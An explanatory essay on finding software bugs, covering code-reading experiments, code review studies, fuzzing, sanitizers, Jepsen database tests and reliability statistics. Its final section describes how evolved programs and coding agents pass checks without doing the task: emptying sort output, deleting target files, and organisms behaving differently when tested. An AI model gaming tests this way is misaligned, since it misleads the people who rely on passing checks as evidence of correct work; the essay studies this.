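*Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* reports an experiment that Juristo, Vegas and colleagues ran eight times at four universities in Spain and Uruguay, with 455 computing students in all. The three C programs had between 146 and 209 lines and seven bugs each. Reading found the smallest share of bugs in all six runs that included it. On average, students found 47 percent of the bugs by reading, 79 percent by functional testing and 78 percent with tests designed to exercise every branch.

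The percentages for readers and testers measure different things, so they don't reverse the NASA result as clearly as they seem to. Readers got credit for a bug if they reported it, while testers got credit if they wrote a test that would expose it, whether or not they noticed the failure. (In one of the eight runs, the students had no computers and never ran their tests.) If these students had overlooked failures as often as Basili and Selby's testers did, their score would have dropped from 79 percent to about 55 percent, and testing would still have beaten reading, but by 8 points instead of 32.

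The remaining gap may be due to experience. The Maryland students also did no better by reading than by functional testing, and only the professionals did. The reading tasks differed too. Basili and Selby gave readers the specification from the start, while Juristo and colleagues made readers write their own description of the program before seeing the specification, which is harder and perhaps artificial.

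Juristo and colleagues also cast doubt on the table of bug types. They planted the same types of bug in each program, but people would easily find a bug in one program and miss its counterpart in another. Reading found far fewer bugs than testing in two of the programs and only slightly fewer in the third, although the third looked much like one of the others. So "reading catches interface bugs" reasonably summarizes one experiment with 13 such bugs, but may not hold elsewhere.

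The practical advice is still to use both reading and testing. Juristo and colleagues, whose results favour testing, recommend reading too, but only as an addition to testing. In the NASA experiment, reading was the better choice for anyone who could use only one method.

### From 365 lines to millions

The longest program in any of these experiments had 365 lines, and there are signs that people would find a smaller share of the bugs in longer ones. Basili and Selby's professionals found 75 percent of the bugs in the list program (147 lines), 47 percent in the text formatter (169 lines) and 28 percent in the 365-line program, which maintained a database of references. But the programs also did different jobs and had different bugs, and three programs are too few to tell whether length was the reason.

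Time is a clearer obstacle. The professionals spent an average of 2.75 hours on programs that averaged 227 lines, or about 80 lines an hour. Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, has more than 41.7 million lines. At that pace, one person working full-time would need about 250 years to read it once and, if the results held for Chromium OS, would still miss a large share of the bugs.

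Large systems also separate the pieces of code that a reader needs to compare. The two routines that disagreed about `LSTEND` were on neighbouring pages of a printout. In a large system they might be in different directories, and different teams might have written them years apart.

The result for professionals therefore applies best when someone has a few hours to read a small, self-contained piece of code with a clear specification, and much everyday code reading happens under very different conditions.

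### Code review at work

Software companies and open-source projects rarely ask anyone to read a whole system. In code review, one or more colleagues read each proposed change before it is added to the main code. A reviewer usually sees the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code, often has no written specification, and has other work to do.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. Developers and managers said the main reason for review was to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified several hundred review comments, only about 14 percent concerned defects, and those were mostly small, local mistakes. Comments about improving the code, such as making it easier to read, were about twice as common. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), also at Microsoft, reported a similar figure of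 about 15 percent in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*.

The title is a stronger claim than the numbers support. A low share of comments about defects could mean that reviewers miss most bugs, or that most changes have few bugs left by the time a reviewer sees them. Telling these apart requires data on the bugs that got through review.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied security defects that reviewers caught or missed in Chromium OS. They searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing words such as "overflow" or "race", read the promising ones, and found 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a security defect. They then traced 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker back to the changes that had introduced them, which gave them 374 reviews in which people had approved a change with a security defect in it.

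It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers catch 516 out of 890, or 58 percent. The two sets come from different searches, and nobody knows how many defects are in neither. Comparing types of defect is safer:

| Type of security defect | Reviews that caught one | Reviews that missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
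| Faulty synchronization between threads | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty checks on input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues explain the pattern by how much code a reviewer has to understand. The C function `strcpy` copies text without checking that there is room for it, so a reviewer who knows this can object after reading a single line. To see that a change uses memory the program has already released, the reviewer has to know when the release happens, and the code for that may be in a file the change doesn't touch.

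The good result for threads is surprising because thread bugs are so hard to reason about, but the method may partly explain it. A defect counts as missed only if somebody later discovers it, and timing bugs can stay hidden for years, as the deadlock in Ptolemy II did. The data probably still omits some reviews that missed a timing bug.

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of what distinguishes the reviews that missed a defect. Reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories, and this was the strongest predictor. They were more likely to catch a defect when the change was a bug fix. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which counts against the open-source saying that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow. Reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss defects, which surprised Paul and colleagues. But the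 study was observational, so experienced reviewers may miss more because they get harder changes or have less time for each one.

Hired specialists miss security defects too. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues paid 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). More experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

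In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner looked for vulnerabilities in nine versions of one web application, both by reading the source and with an automated tool that attacks the running program from outside. Reading found more, but the tool was a useful complement.

### Where reviewers direct their attention

Some bugs escape because reviewers aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked about 180 developers what they focus on during review. Most of them worked on software where security matters, yet only 9 mentioned security. When then asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it. Some of the 111 may have given the answer that sounded right, and others may consider security so routinely that they didn't think to mention it.

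A file's name can also affect whether reviewers find its bugs, because review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, examined 219,476 proposed changes to Java projects and found that files near the top of the list received more comments. That could have had other causes, so they also ran an experiment. They planted two unrelated bugs in two files of one change, gave it to 106 people, and swapped the positions of the two files for some of them. Position made no difference for one bug, but the odds of finding the other were 64 percent lower when its file came last than when it came first.

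A 64 percent reduction in the odds lowers the share of reviewers who find a bug by less than 64 percent. If half of the reviewers find a bug in the first file, the odds are 1 to 1. In the last file, the odds would be 0.36 to 1, so about 26 percent of reviewers would find it.

### Why careful readers misread code

People read a program by recognizing familiar patterns, guessing from the names what the code is for, and looking closely only at what seems odd, rather than working through it as a processor does. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) tested this in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* by asking novice and advanced programmers to fill in a missing line in short programs. Some programs followed the usual conventions and others broke them, for example by using the name `MAX` for a variable that held the smallest value so far. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices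 on the conventional programs, but only a little better on the others.

Experts read code quickly largely because they rely on conventions, and they make mistakes when the code departs from them. Readers tend to assume that a variable called `mid` holds the midpoint and that a routine called `REVERSE` reverses its input. Reading by stepwise abstraction is slow because readers have to work out what the code does before they accept what its name suggests.

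None of these experiments used code written by AI models. Such code often has conventional names and a tidy layout, which could make its bugs harder for people to notice, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

Single expressions can also mislead people. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code*, call the smallest confusing patterns "atoms of confusion". Here is one in C:

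`printf("%d", 013);`

Printing `013` in C gives 11, because C reads a number with a leading zero in base 8, where 13 means 8 + 3. Other atoms of confusion include `a = b++`, which gives `a` the value that `b` had before the increase, and expressions that depend on which operator C applies first. Gopstein and colleagues asked 73 programmers to work out by hand what tiny programs would print. Each confusing program had a plainer version that did the same thing, and people made significantly more mistakes on the confusing ones. In a second experiment, 43 people worked through longer programs with and without the confusing patterns.

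In a follow-up study of 14 large C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, the same research group found an atom about once every 23 lines. Atoms were also more common in code that developers later changed to fix a bug. Unlike most causes of misreading, atoms are easy to fix, since a programmer can usually write the plainer version.

Rewriting an expression doesn't help when the surprise is inside a library. Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) use the term "API blindspots" for ways in which programmers misunderstand a library's interface, or API, and so introduce a vulnerability. For example, a Java program might let users download their reports like this:

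`File f = new File("reports", name);`

If a user supplies the name `../accounts.db`, the program opens a file outside the `reports` folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". The line appears to pick a file from `reports`, and nothing in it shows that `File` allows this. The defect is a missing check on input, the type that Chromium OS reviewers missed in 72 reviews and caught in 9.

In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira and colleagues gave 109 developers short Java puzzles and asked what the code would do. Some of the puzzles used library functions with a known trap. Developers were less accurate on those puzzles and less likely to notice that the code might be unsafe. The effect was stronger for functions that read and write data, and for puzzles with more branches. Developers with more years of programming or higher scores on tests of memory and reasoning were no better at spotting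 the traps.

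## What does running a program reveal, and what does it miss?

Someone reading the code for Java's binary search had to remember how an `int` behaves near the top of its range to find the overflow. The user who reported it in 2004 didn't need to know this, because the program crashed. A run also reflects much that the source code doesn't show, including the compiler's choices, the installed libraries and the processor.

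A tester has to choose inputs that trigger a bug and then recognize the wrong result. Basili and Selby's testers did both imperfectly. Automated methods give one or both jobs to a machine, which can try millions of inputs overnight.

### Random input

Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, describe how their work on fuzzing began with a noisy phone line. One of them was working from home over a dial-up connection on a stormy night, and the rain added stray characters to what he typed. The noise was no surprise, but it crashed basic Unix programs. The three then made noise on purpose:

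1. A program named `fuzz` produces a stream of random characters, up to 100,000 of them. Some streams contain only printable characters, while others include control characters and zero bytes.
2. A script feeds the stream to a utility, such as a compiler or a mail program. Editors and other interactive programs expect a terminal, so a second program imitates one.
3. The script records whether the utility crashed, and saves any input that crashed it.
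4. A person uses the saved input to track down the bug.

The tests covered 88 utilities, though not every system had all of them. On IBM's AIX 1.1, a commercial release that had been through product testing, 12 of 49 utilities crashed or hung. On the other five systems with full results, between 25 and 33 percent did. One of the bugs came from the same programming practice that the 1988 Internet worm had used as one of its ways to break into computers.

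Random characters work as a test because everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash or hang, whatever its specification. The method's main weakness is that it doesn't check whether the output is correct. Miller and colleagues counted a run as a success if the program ended normally, so a sorting program that returned its lines in the wrong order would have passed.

A few years later, Miller, Koski and colleagues found in *fuzz revisited* that every system they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, but failure rates were still significant. The GNU and Linux utilities did noticeably better than the commercial ones. Researchers have since fuzzed AI-written utilities alongside human-written ones.

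### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Random input tends to get stuck at a program's first check. Suppose a program crashes only when its input starts with the word DATE:

```
if (s[0] == 'D')
  if (s[1] == 'A')
    if (s[2] == 'T')
      if (s[3] == 'E')
        crash();
```

Each byte has 256 possible values, so four random bytes spell DATE once in 256⁴ tries, or about 4.3 billion. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as AFL and libFuzzer, do much better because they record which parts of the program each run reaches. They repeat a simple loop:

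1. Start with a few sample inputs, or seeds, such as `0000`.
2. Pick one and change it slightly, for example by replacing a byte.
3. Run the program on the result.
4. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, keep the new input for further changes. Otherwise throw it away.

If each change replaces one of the four bytes with a random value, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning `0000` into `D000`. That input gets past the first `if`, so the fuzzer keeps it and looks for the second letter. If the fuzzer always works from its latest success, each letter takes about 1,024 tries and the whole word about 4,096.

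The loop depends on partly correct inputs reaching new code. If the program reads the four bytes as one number and tests `if (n == 1145132101)`, an input with three letters right reaches no new code, and the odds go back to 1 in 4.3 billion. Some fuzzers get round this by watching the comparison and copying the number from it into the input.

Executing a line also doesn't always expose its faults. Searching a ten-element array executes the faulty midpoint line in binary search, so coverage feedback would not guide a fuzzer toward the array of about a billion elements needed to trigger the fault.

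### Errors that don't stop the program

In C, a program can go wrong and carry on:

```
char name[8];
name[8] = 'x';
```

The array has positions 0 to 7, so the second line writes just past its end. The `x` may overwrite another variable, or a byte that nothing uses. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes may miss the error.

Sanitizers are compiler options that add checks for errors like this. AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and keeps a table of the bytes that the program may use. The program checks the table before each read or write, and stops with a report at the first violation. AddressSanitizer also temporarily prevents released memory from being reused and marks it as forbidden, which catches code that uses memory after releasing it. The Chromium OS reviewers usually missed this kind of defect because they had to know when the memory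 was released, which the sanitizer tracks as the program runs.

Other sanitizers report undefined behaviour such as signed overflow, or two threads that use the same memory without coordination. The extra checks often make a program run at half its normal speed or less, so developers mostly use sanitizers for testing and leave them out of what they ship.

A sanitizer can detect errors only in the run it is checking. In a C version of the binary search, it would report the overflow in `low + high` as soon as it happened, but that would require searching an array of more than a billion elements. A sanitizer also checks only for violations of the language's rules, so it would not catch the shop checkout that gives members 10 percent off their gift wrap.

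### Comparing two programs that should agree

To catch a wrong answer, a tester needs some idea of the right one. If a second program is supposed to do the same job, the tester can run both on the same input and investigate when the outputs differ. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require a list of correct answers.

Differential testing suits C compilers well because there are many of them and they should all follow one standard. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, generates random C programs that each print a checksum, a single number that depends on the final values of the program's variables. The tester compiles each program with several compilers, at several optimization levels, and runs the results. If four versions print one number and a fifth prints another, the compiler that produced the fifth is probably at fault.

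Csmith has to avoid undefined behaviour in these programs, because two correct compilers could disagree about a program that contains it. By 2011, after three years of testing, Csmith's developers had reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested had crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others, so correct source code can still compile to a faulty program.

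Differential testing misses any mistake that both programs share. Java's standard library and GNU's separate implementation had the same binary search bug and crashed with the same error, so comparing the two would have shown no difference.

### Making the environment fail

In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller and colleagues also simulated running out of memory, and almost half of the utilities they tested this way crashed. The programmers had assumed that requests for memory would succeed. Deliberately breaking an assumption about a program's environment to see how the program responds is called fault injection.

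Databases are an obvious target for testing because their makers promise that data will survive crashes and network failures. Jepsen, a group that tests databases and similar systems, publishes analyses that compare each system's behaviour with its documentation. One of these, *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025), covers a database for financial accounts that keeps copies of its data on several machines.

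TigerBeetle's maker promises "strong serializability". All requests must appear to take effect one at a time, and if one request finishes before another starts, the second must see the first one's effects. The test works like this:

1. Three to six machines run the database together.
2. Client programs send randomly generated requests and record when each one started, when it finished and what came back. Most purely random transfers would involve accounts that don't exist, so the generator keeps track of which accounts probably do.
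3. Meanwhile, another program kills or pauses database processes, cuts network links, moves clocks by up to hundreds of seconds and corrupts files on disk.
4. Afterwards, a consistency checker works out whether any single order of the requests could explain all the answers.

The checker draws an arrow from request A to request B if A finished before B started, and another from each request to the one with the next timestamp. Suppose a deposit finishes at noon and someone asks for the balance a minute later. If the database gave the balance request the earlier timestamp, the arrows form a loop, and no order of the requests can match both real time and the timestamps.

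If there is no loop, the checker replays the requests in timestamp order through a simplified model of TigerBeetle and compares every answer. The model, which has more than 1,600 lines of code, handles one request at a time and has no network or disk, so it avoids much of what makes the real database hard to get right.

Kingsbury found seven crashes, some long delays and two safety issues, in which callers got wrong or incomplete answers. One safety issue was trivial, since it only involved wrong timestamps from a debugging feature added for the test. The other was serious, because queries that filtered on two fields at once often left out some or all of the matching records, even when every machine was healthy. By version 0.16.30, the last one tested, TigerBeetle appeared to provide strong serializability, as promised, through every combination of faults that Kingsbury tried.

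### A bug that four fuzzers missed

The query bug surprised TigerBeetle's developers, who had about 20 fuzzers, four of which ran queries. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains why the fuzzers missed it.

To answer a query with two conditions, TigerBeetle goes through two sorted lists and looks for entries that are in both. Suppose transfers 2, 5, 9 and 40 meet the first condition, and transfers 9, 12 and 40 meet the second. The second list starts at 9, so nothing below 9 can be in both, and the database skips ahead to 9 in the first list and finds a match. It then reaches 40 in the first list and 12 in the second, skips ahead in the second, and finds another match at 40. The bug was in a check used when skipping, which should have kept the database from scanning the same records twice but could instead make it stop too early and miss the remaining results.

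Two of the four fuzzers never combined lists. The other two did, but the developers had simplified the test data to make the answers easier to check. Transfers made for the first query had a code of 1, a second field of 1,000 and a third of 1,000,000; those for the second query had 2, 2,000 and 2,000,000; and so on. Any transfer that met one of a query's conditions therefore met the others too. Because the lists always matched, the database never had to skip, and the bug could not appear. When the developers switched to arbitrary data and a more detailed model of the right answers, the fuzzer reproduced the bug easily.

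A second blind spot arose because TigerBeetle's own simulator corrupted whole disk sectors. The database detected the wrong checksum and repaired the sector. When Kingsbury flipped single bits instead, some fell in unused padding that the checksum didn't cover. The checksum passed, but a later check found that the padding was no longer all zeros, and the server shut down.

In both cases, the developers could have run their fuzzers for years without a failure. TigerBeetle warns that when a fuzzer stops finding bugs, it may have exhausted only the program behaviour it can reach.

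### ParticleDB

On 31 October 2026 Jepsen published a much less favorable report, *ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026), which lists 96 issues in a database from the software company Orkes. ParticleDB is meant for AI agents and applications, and combines ordinary SQL tables with a key-value store, similarity search, live analytics and user-written functions.

Many of the issues are familiar, such as crashes, deadlocks and lost data, but others are stranger. Some rows were partly invisible and impossible to delete, tables that a user had deleted came back in distorted form, and strings turned into integers. Jepsen's announcement of the report also mentions an issue with the filter `WHERE 4 = 5`, which no row can satisfy.

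Most of the issues could be triggered with one server, one client and no faults, so it was mostly unnecessary to kill processes or cut networks. In a few minutes, a developer can write a test that stores a word and reads it back, which can catch a string that has become a number.

The losses that persisted longest involved transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that should take effect together. Once a database reports that a transaction has committed, its changes are supposed to be permanent. In its default mode, ParticleDB lost committed writes during normal operation, and it still did so in the last version Kingsbury tested. Its strictest mode allowed "lost updates", the database version of the two threads that each add 1 to a counter. If two customers pay $10 and $20 into an account and both transactions read a starting balance of $100, one overwrites the other, and the account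 ends up with $110 or $120 instead of $130.

Orkes had advertised something quite different:

| Orkes's claim | Kingsbury's finding |
|---|---|
| "Full ACID", the standard set of guarantees for reliable transactions | Committed writes disappeared in normal operation |
| The default mode, `occ`, is "safe under concurrency" | The same losses continued in the last version tested |
| The strictest mode offers "full serialization" | It allowed lost updates |
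| The database is "formally proven" | Nobody could supply the formal specification during the tests |
| Users can request a level of isolation between transactions with a standard SQL command | ParticleDB rejected some requests and silently ignored others |

The I in ACID stands for isolation, which means that transactions running at the same time don't interfere with each other. The text just below the "Full ACID" slogan specified only "snapshot isolation", which is weaker. Each transaction sees the data as it stood when the transaction began, and the database stops one of two simultaneous transactions only if both change the same record. Suppose a couple have $100 in each of two accounts, and their bank lets either account go negative as long as the total doesn't. They each withdraw $200 from a different account at the same moment. Both transactions see a total of $200 and go through, leaving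 the couple $200 overdrawn.

Jepsen judges a database by the claims in its documentation and marketing, but it was sometimes hard to tell from these what ParticleDB was supposed to do. One document described the `sync` setting as having "stronger durability" than `groupsync`, while Orkes's internal guide for operators described the two as equally durable. Another page described two modes as "Jepsen-safe" without explaining the term.

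Orkes paid for the research, but Jepsen's customers don't control the results. Its contracts have given Jepsen final approval over the content of its analyses since 2016. Orkes had fixed all but ten of the issues by the last version Kingsbury tested, 1.1.18.11.rc-22. It has since released 1.1.19-rc.13, which it says resolves the rest.

The tests covered only part of what Orkes offers. The builds Kingsbury received couldn't copy data between servers, so the report covers ParticleDB on a single machine. Those builds also came after a major rewrite, while existing customers were running version 1.0.0, which had fewer features.

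### Did AI cause the bugs?

Jepsen describes ParticleDB as "built for and with AI", which could mean anything from a few AI-suggested lines to a database that coding agents wrote almost entirely. The phrase also leaves unclear how much of the code people reviewed.

The comparison with TigerBeetle is tempting:

| | TigerBeetle | ParticleDB |
|---|---|---|
| Issues listed | 12 | 96 |
| What it stores | Accounts and transfers | SQL tables, key-value data, vectors and more |
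| Test set-up | Several servers, many kinds of fault | One server |
| Last version tested | Appeared to keep its main promise | Lost committed writes |

But the two databases differ in too many ways for this to show that AI was the cause. TigerBeetle does much less, so there is less to get wrong, and Kingsbury attributes its robustness largely to extensive testing. People who built something as broad as ParticleDB without that testing might also have produced many bugs.

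Earlier reports show that people can make similar mistakes without AI. Jepsen found 19 issues in FaunaDB in 2019, including indexes that could fail to return negative numbers. In 2020 it found 21 in early builds of Redis-Raft, which lost all data whenever one server took over from another. MongoDB claimed "full ACID" guarantees that it didn't meet. Even PostgreSQL, one of the most trusted databases, had a bug in its strictest mode that seems to have lasted from version 9.1, released in 2011, until Jepsen noticed it in 2020.

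Orkes's older product also had serious bugs. In *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested a system for running multi-step business processes that Netflix engineers originally built and released in 2016. It could permanently lose a process, or mark one as complete although its tasks had never run. Orkes has patched these problems. Its engineers may have used AI on Conductor in recent years, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

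Ninety-six is still an unusually high count, more than four times Redis-Raft's. Fast, AI-assisted development plausibly contributed, but separating its effect from the effects of haste, breadth and limited testing would require data from many more databases, or an experiment in which people and AI models build the same thing.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a tester runs a program many times and sees no failures. If the program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use, and the tester picks n of those inputs at random, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95 percent upper bound, the tester looks for the p at which such luck would have a probability of only 5 percent:

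(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from one in several thousand. A shop that handles a million orders a day could have this record and still get up to 1,000 of them wrong. Lowering the bound to one wrong order a day would take three million clean runs.

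The formula also relies on the test inputs resembling real use, which is often the hardest condition to meet. A billion searches of small arrays without a failure would give a bound of three failures per billion for the faulty binary search. That bound holds for people who search small arrays, but it was worthless to the user with 1.1 billion bytes, whose inputs had a different distribution. Fuzzers make this problem worse because they are designed to generate inputs unlike those of ordinary users. TigerBeetle's two query fuzzers found no failures on their own tidy data, while real queries with two conditions routinely lost results.

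Counting near-identical runs separately doesn't help either. A shop that tests the same order 3,000 times has learned about only one order. If the tester overlooks some failures, the bound has to rise. A tester who notices only 70 percent of failures, as Basili and Selby's did, can claim a bound of 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14 percent, after 3,000 runs that looked clean.

A low failure rate in ordinary use offers little protection against attackers, who look for the one input in a trillion that breaks a program and then send it as often as they like.

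### One failure in a billion hours

In some systems, even one failure in a million hours is too many. Civil aviation, for example, commonly sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For software that runs continuously, the same formula applies with hours in place of runs, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

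Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers two apparent solutions.

As developers find and fix bugs, a program's failures usually become rarer. "Reliability growth" models extrapolate from this trend in observed failures to predict how often the program will fail in future. But once a program fails only every few million hours, it takes millions of hours to observe the next failure. Butler and Finelli conclude that these models don't remove the need for an excessive amount of testing.

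A more ingenious approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁵)², or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Testing each version to the standard of one failure in 100,000 hours takes only 300,000 hours, which a hundred computers can do in about four months.

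This reasoning depends on the versions failing independently. If one failure in a thousand affects two versions at once, the majority will be wrong at a rate of at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times too often. Separate teams can easily make the same mistake, as happened with binary search in the two Java libraries. They may also work from the same faulty specification, in which case all three versions can give the same wrong answer.

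Showing by experiment that shared failures are rare enough would again take billions of hours of observation. In a shorter paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that the subjective arguments for independence aren't strong enough to justify assuming it.

Their argument concerns extreme reliability, and testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly describes the levels that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can put a useful number on software reliability in at least one realistic case, though probably not in all. For an emergency shutdown system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 times when needed, 30,000 realistic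 trials without a failure are enough. Engineers can often simulate that many in a reasonable time. If they then change the program, the old trials no longer strictly apply, and the count starts again.

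## How can a program pass its checks without doing what was wanted?

The 3/n rule for clean runs assumes that nobody shaped the program to fit the test inputs. If a person or an automatic search keeps changing a program until it passes the tests, the clean runs mainly show that it fits those tests.

### Why so many wrong programs pass

Suppose a program receives a whole number from 0 to 255 and answers yes or no, for example to report whether the number is prime. A table of 256 answers describes everything it does, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible behaviours, or about 10⁷⁷, and only one is right. Ten tests fix ten of the answers and leave the other 246 free, so about 10⁷⁴ behaviours pass all ten. Each further test halves that count, but after 100 tests about 10⁴⁷ behaviours still pass, and all but one of them are wrong.

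This rarely matters when a person writes the program, because the programmer's aim rules out far more possibilities than the tests do. Nearly all of those tables are gibberish, and someone trying to find primes will usually write something that finds them, perhaps with a mistake about 0 or 1.

An automatic search may select programs using only the tests. If a correct program and a wrong one get the same score, the search keeps whichever it finds first. That is often the wrong one, since loopholes tend to be easier to find than correct solutions. If the score also rewards speed, the wrong program may score higher than the correct one, because skipping part of the job takes less time.

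Exploiting a loophole in the checks doesn't require an intention to deceive, as Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They suggest that human developers do it less often because they know things that nobody wrote down. Krakovna and colleagues give a human example, a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers.

Coding agents are between a programmer and a blind search. An agent has the task description and has learned from a lot of human code, so its first attempt is far from random. But it then revises the program in response to failed tests, error messages and benchmark scores, and it can also learn from each of these what the checker rewards.

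### How much a pass is worth

This weakens tests as evidence. Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 candidate programs are correct and that correct programs always pass.

| | Tests hidden from the builder | Tests the builder worked against |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a wrong program passes | 5% | 50% |
| Correct programs that pass | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that a passing program is correct | 600/620 = 97% | 600/800 = 75% |

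The same calculation works with odds. Before the tests, the odds that a program is correct are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. A pass multiplies these odds by the chance that a correct program passes divided by the chance that a wrong one does. This ratio is 1/0.05 = 20 for the hidden tests, which raises the odds to 30 to 1, and 1/0.5 = 2 for the others, which raises them to 3 to 1. If every wrong program passed, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the odds unchanged.

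A wrong program is more likely to pass its checks if an agent can keep retrying. If each wrong attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that learns from the error messages may need fewer tries.

The result also depends heavily on the share of candidates that are correct to begin with. On a hard task where only 10 percent are correct, a candidate that passes the hidden tests would have a 69 percent chance of being correct, and one that passes the other tests would have an 18 percent chance.

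Working against tests also fixes real bugs, a benefit the table leaves out. Suppose it raises the share of correct programs from 60 to 80 percent. A passing program is then correct 800 times out of 900, or 89 percent of the time. The programs are better, but a pass raises confidence that a program is correct by only 9 points, compared with 37 for the hidden tests in the table.

The held-out tests that Sion and April rely on avoid this loss, but only while they stay held out. A builder that can resubmit without limit can eventually get a wrong program through, even if it is told only "pass" or "fail" each time.

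### Programs that evolved

Researchers in digital evolution have known about this problem for decades. They write a fitness function, which scores each candidate, and a computer copies the best candidates with random changes for many generations. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from people surprised by their results. The anecdotes were chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits", so they can't show how often these surprises happen, but Lehman and colleagues believe that badly chosen fitness functions are probably the most common source.

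GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving their code, with the number of tests passed as the score. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order, roughly like this:

```
for i = 0 to length(output) - 2:
    if output[i] > output[i+1]: fail
pass
```

GenProg's repair to a sorting program made it return an empty list every time. The test loops over neighbouring items in the output to check that they are in order. An empty list has no items to compare, so the loop never runs and the test passes.

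In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched target files stored on the computer. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code gave every program full marks when the files were missing. In a third experiment, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses none.

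Correcting a measure can create a new loophole. Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump, and first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. The results looked very good until Krcah watched the creatures move. The new winners were long poles with a heavy block on top. As they fell over head first, they kicked the foot of the pole high into the air, which raised the measured block without any jump.

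Other loopholes came from false assumptions about the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. This should have taken many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, so it scored the landing as putting no stress on the aircraft or pilot. A similar overflow in binary search stayed hidden for years because almost nobody supplied the inputs that trigger it. Feldt's evolutionary search found the overflow quickly because solutions that triggered it scored well.

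Charles Ofria's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on tests. He was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent mutations from making them copy faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the surviving mutants stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly everywhere else.

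Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but some mutants now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time, so a mutant that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The mutants that had passed the tests did so without understanding that they were being tested. They survived because Ofria had deleted only the mutants that copied quickly during the test.

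### Sakana AI's fast kernels

Language models can replace random mutation. On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced a system in which several models wrote and revised CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as those of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52, but a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

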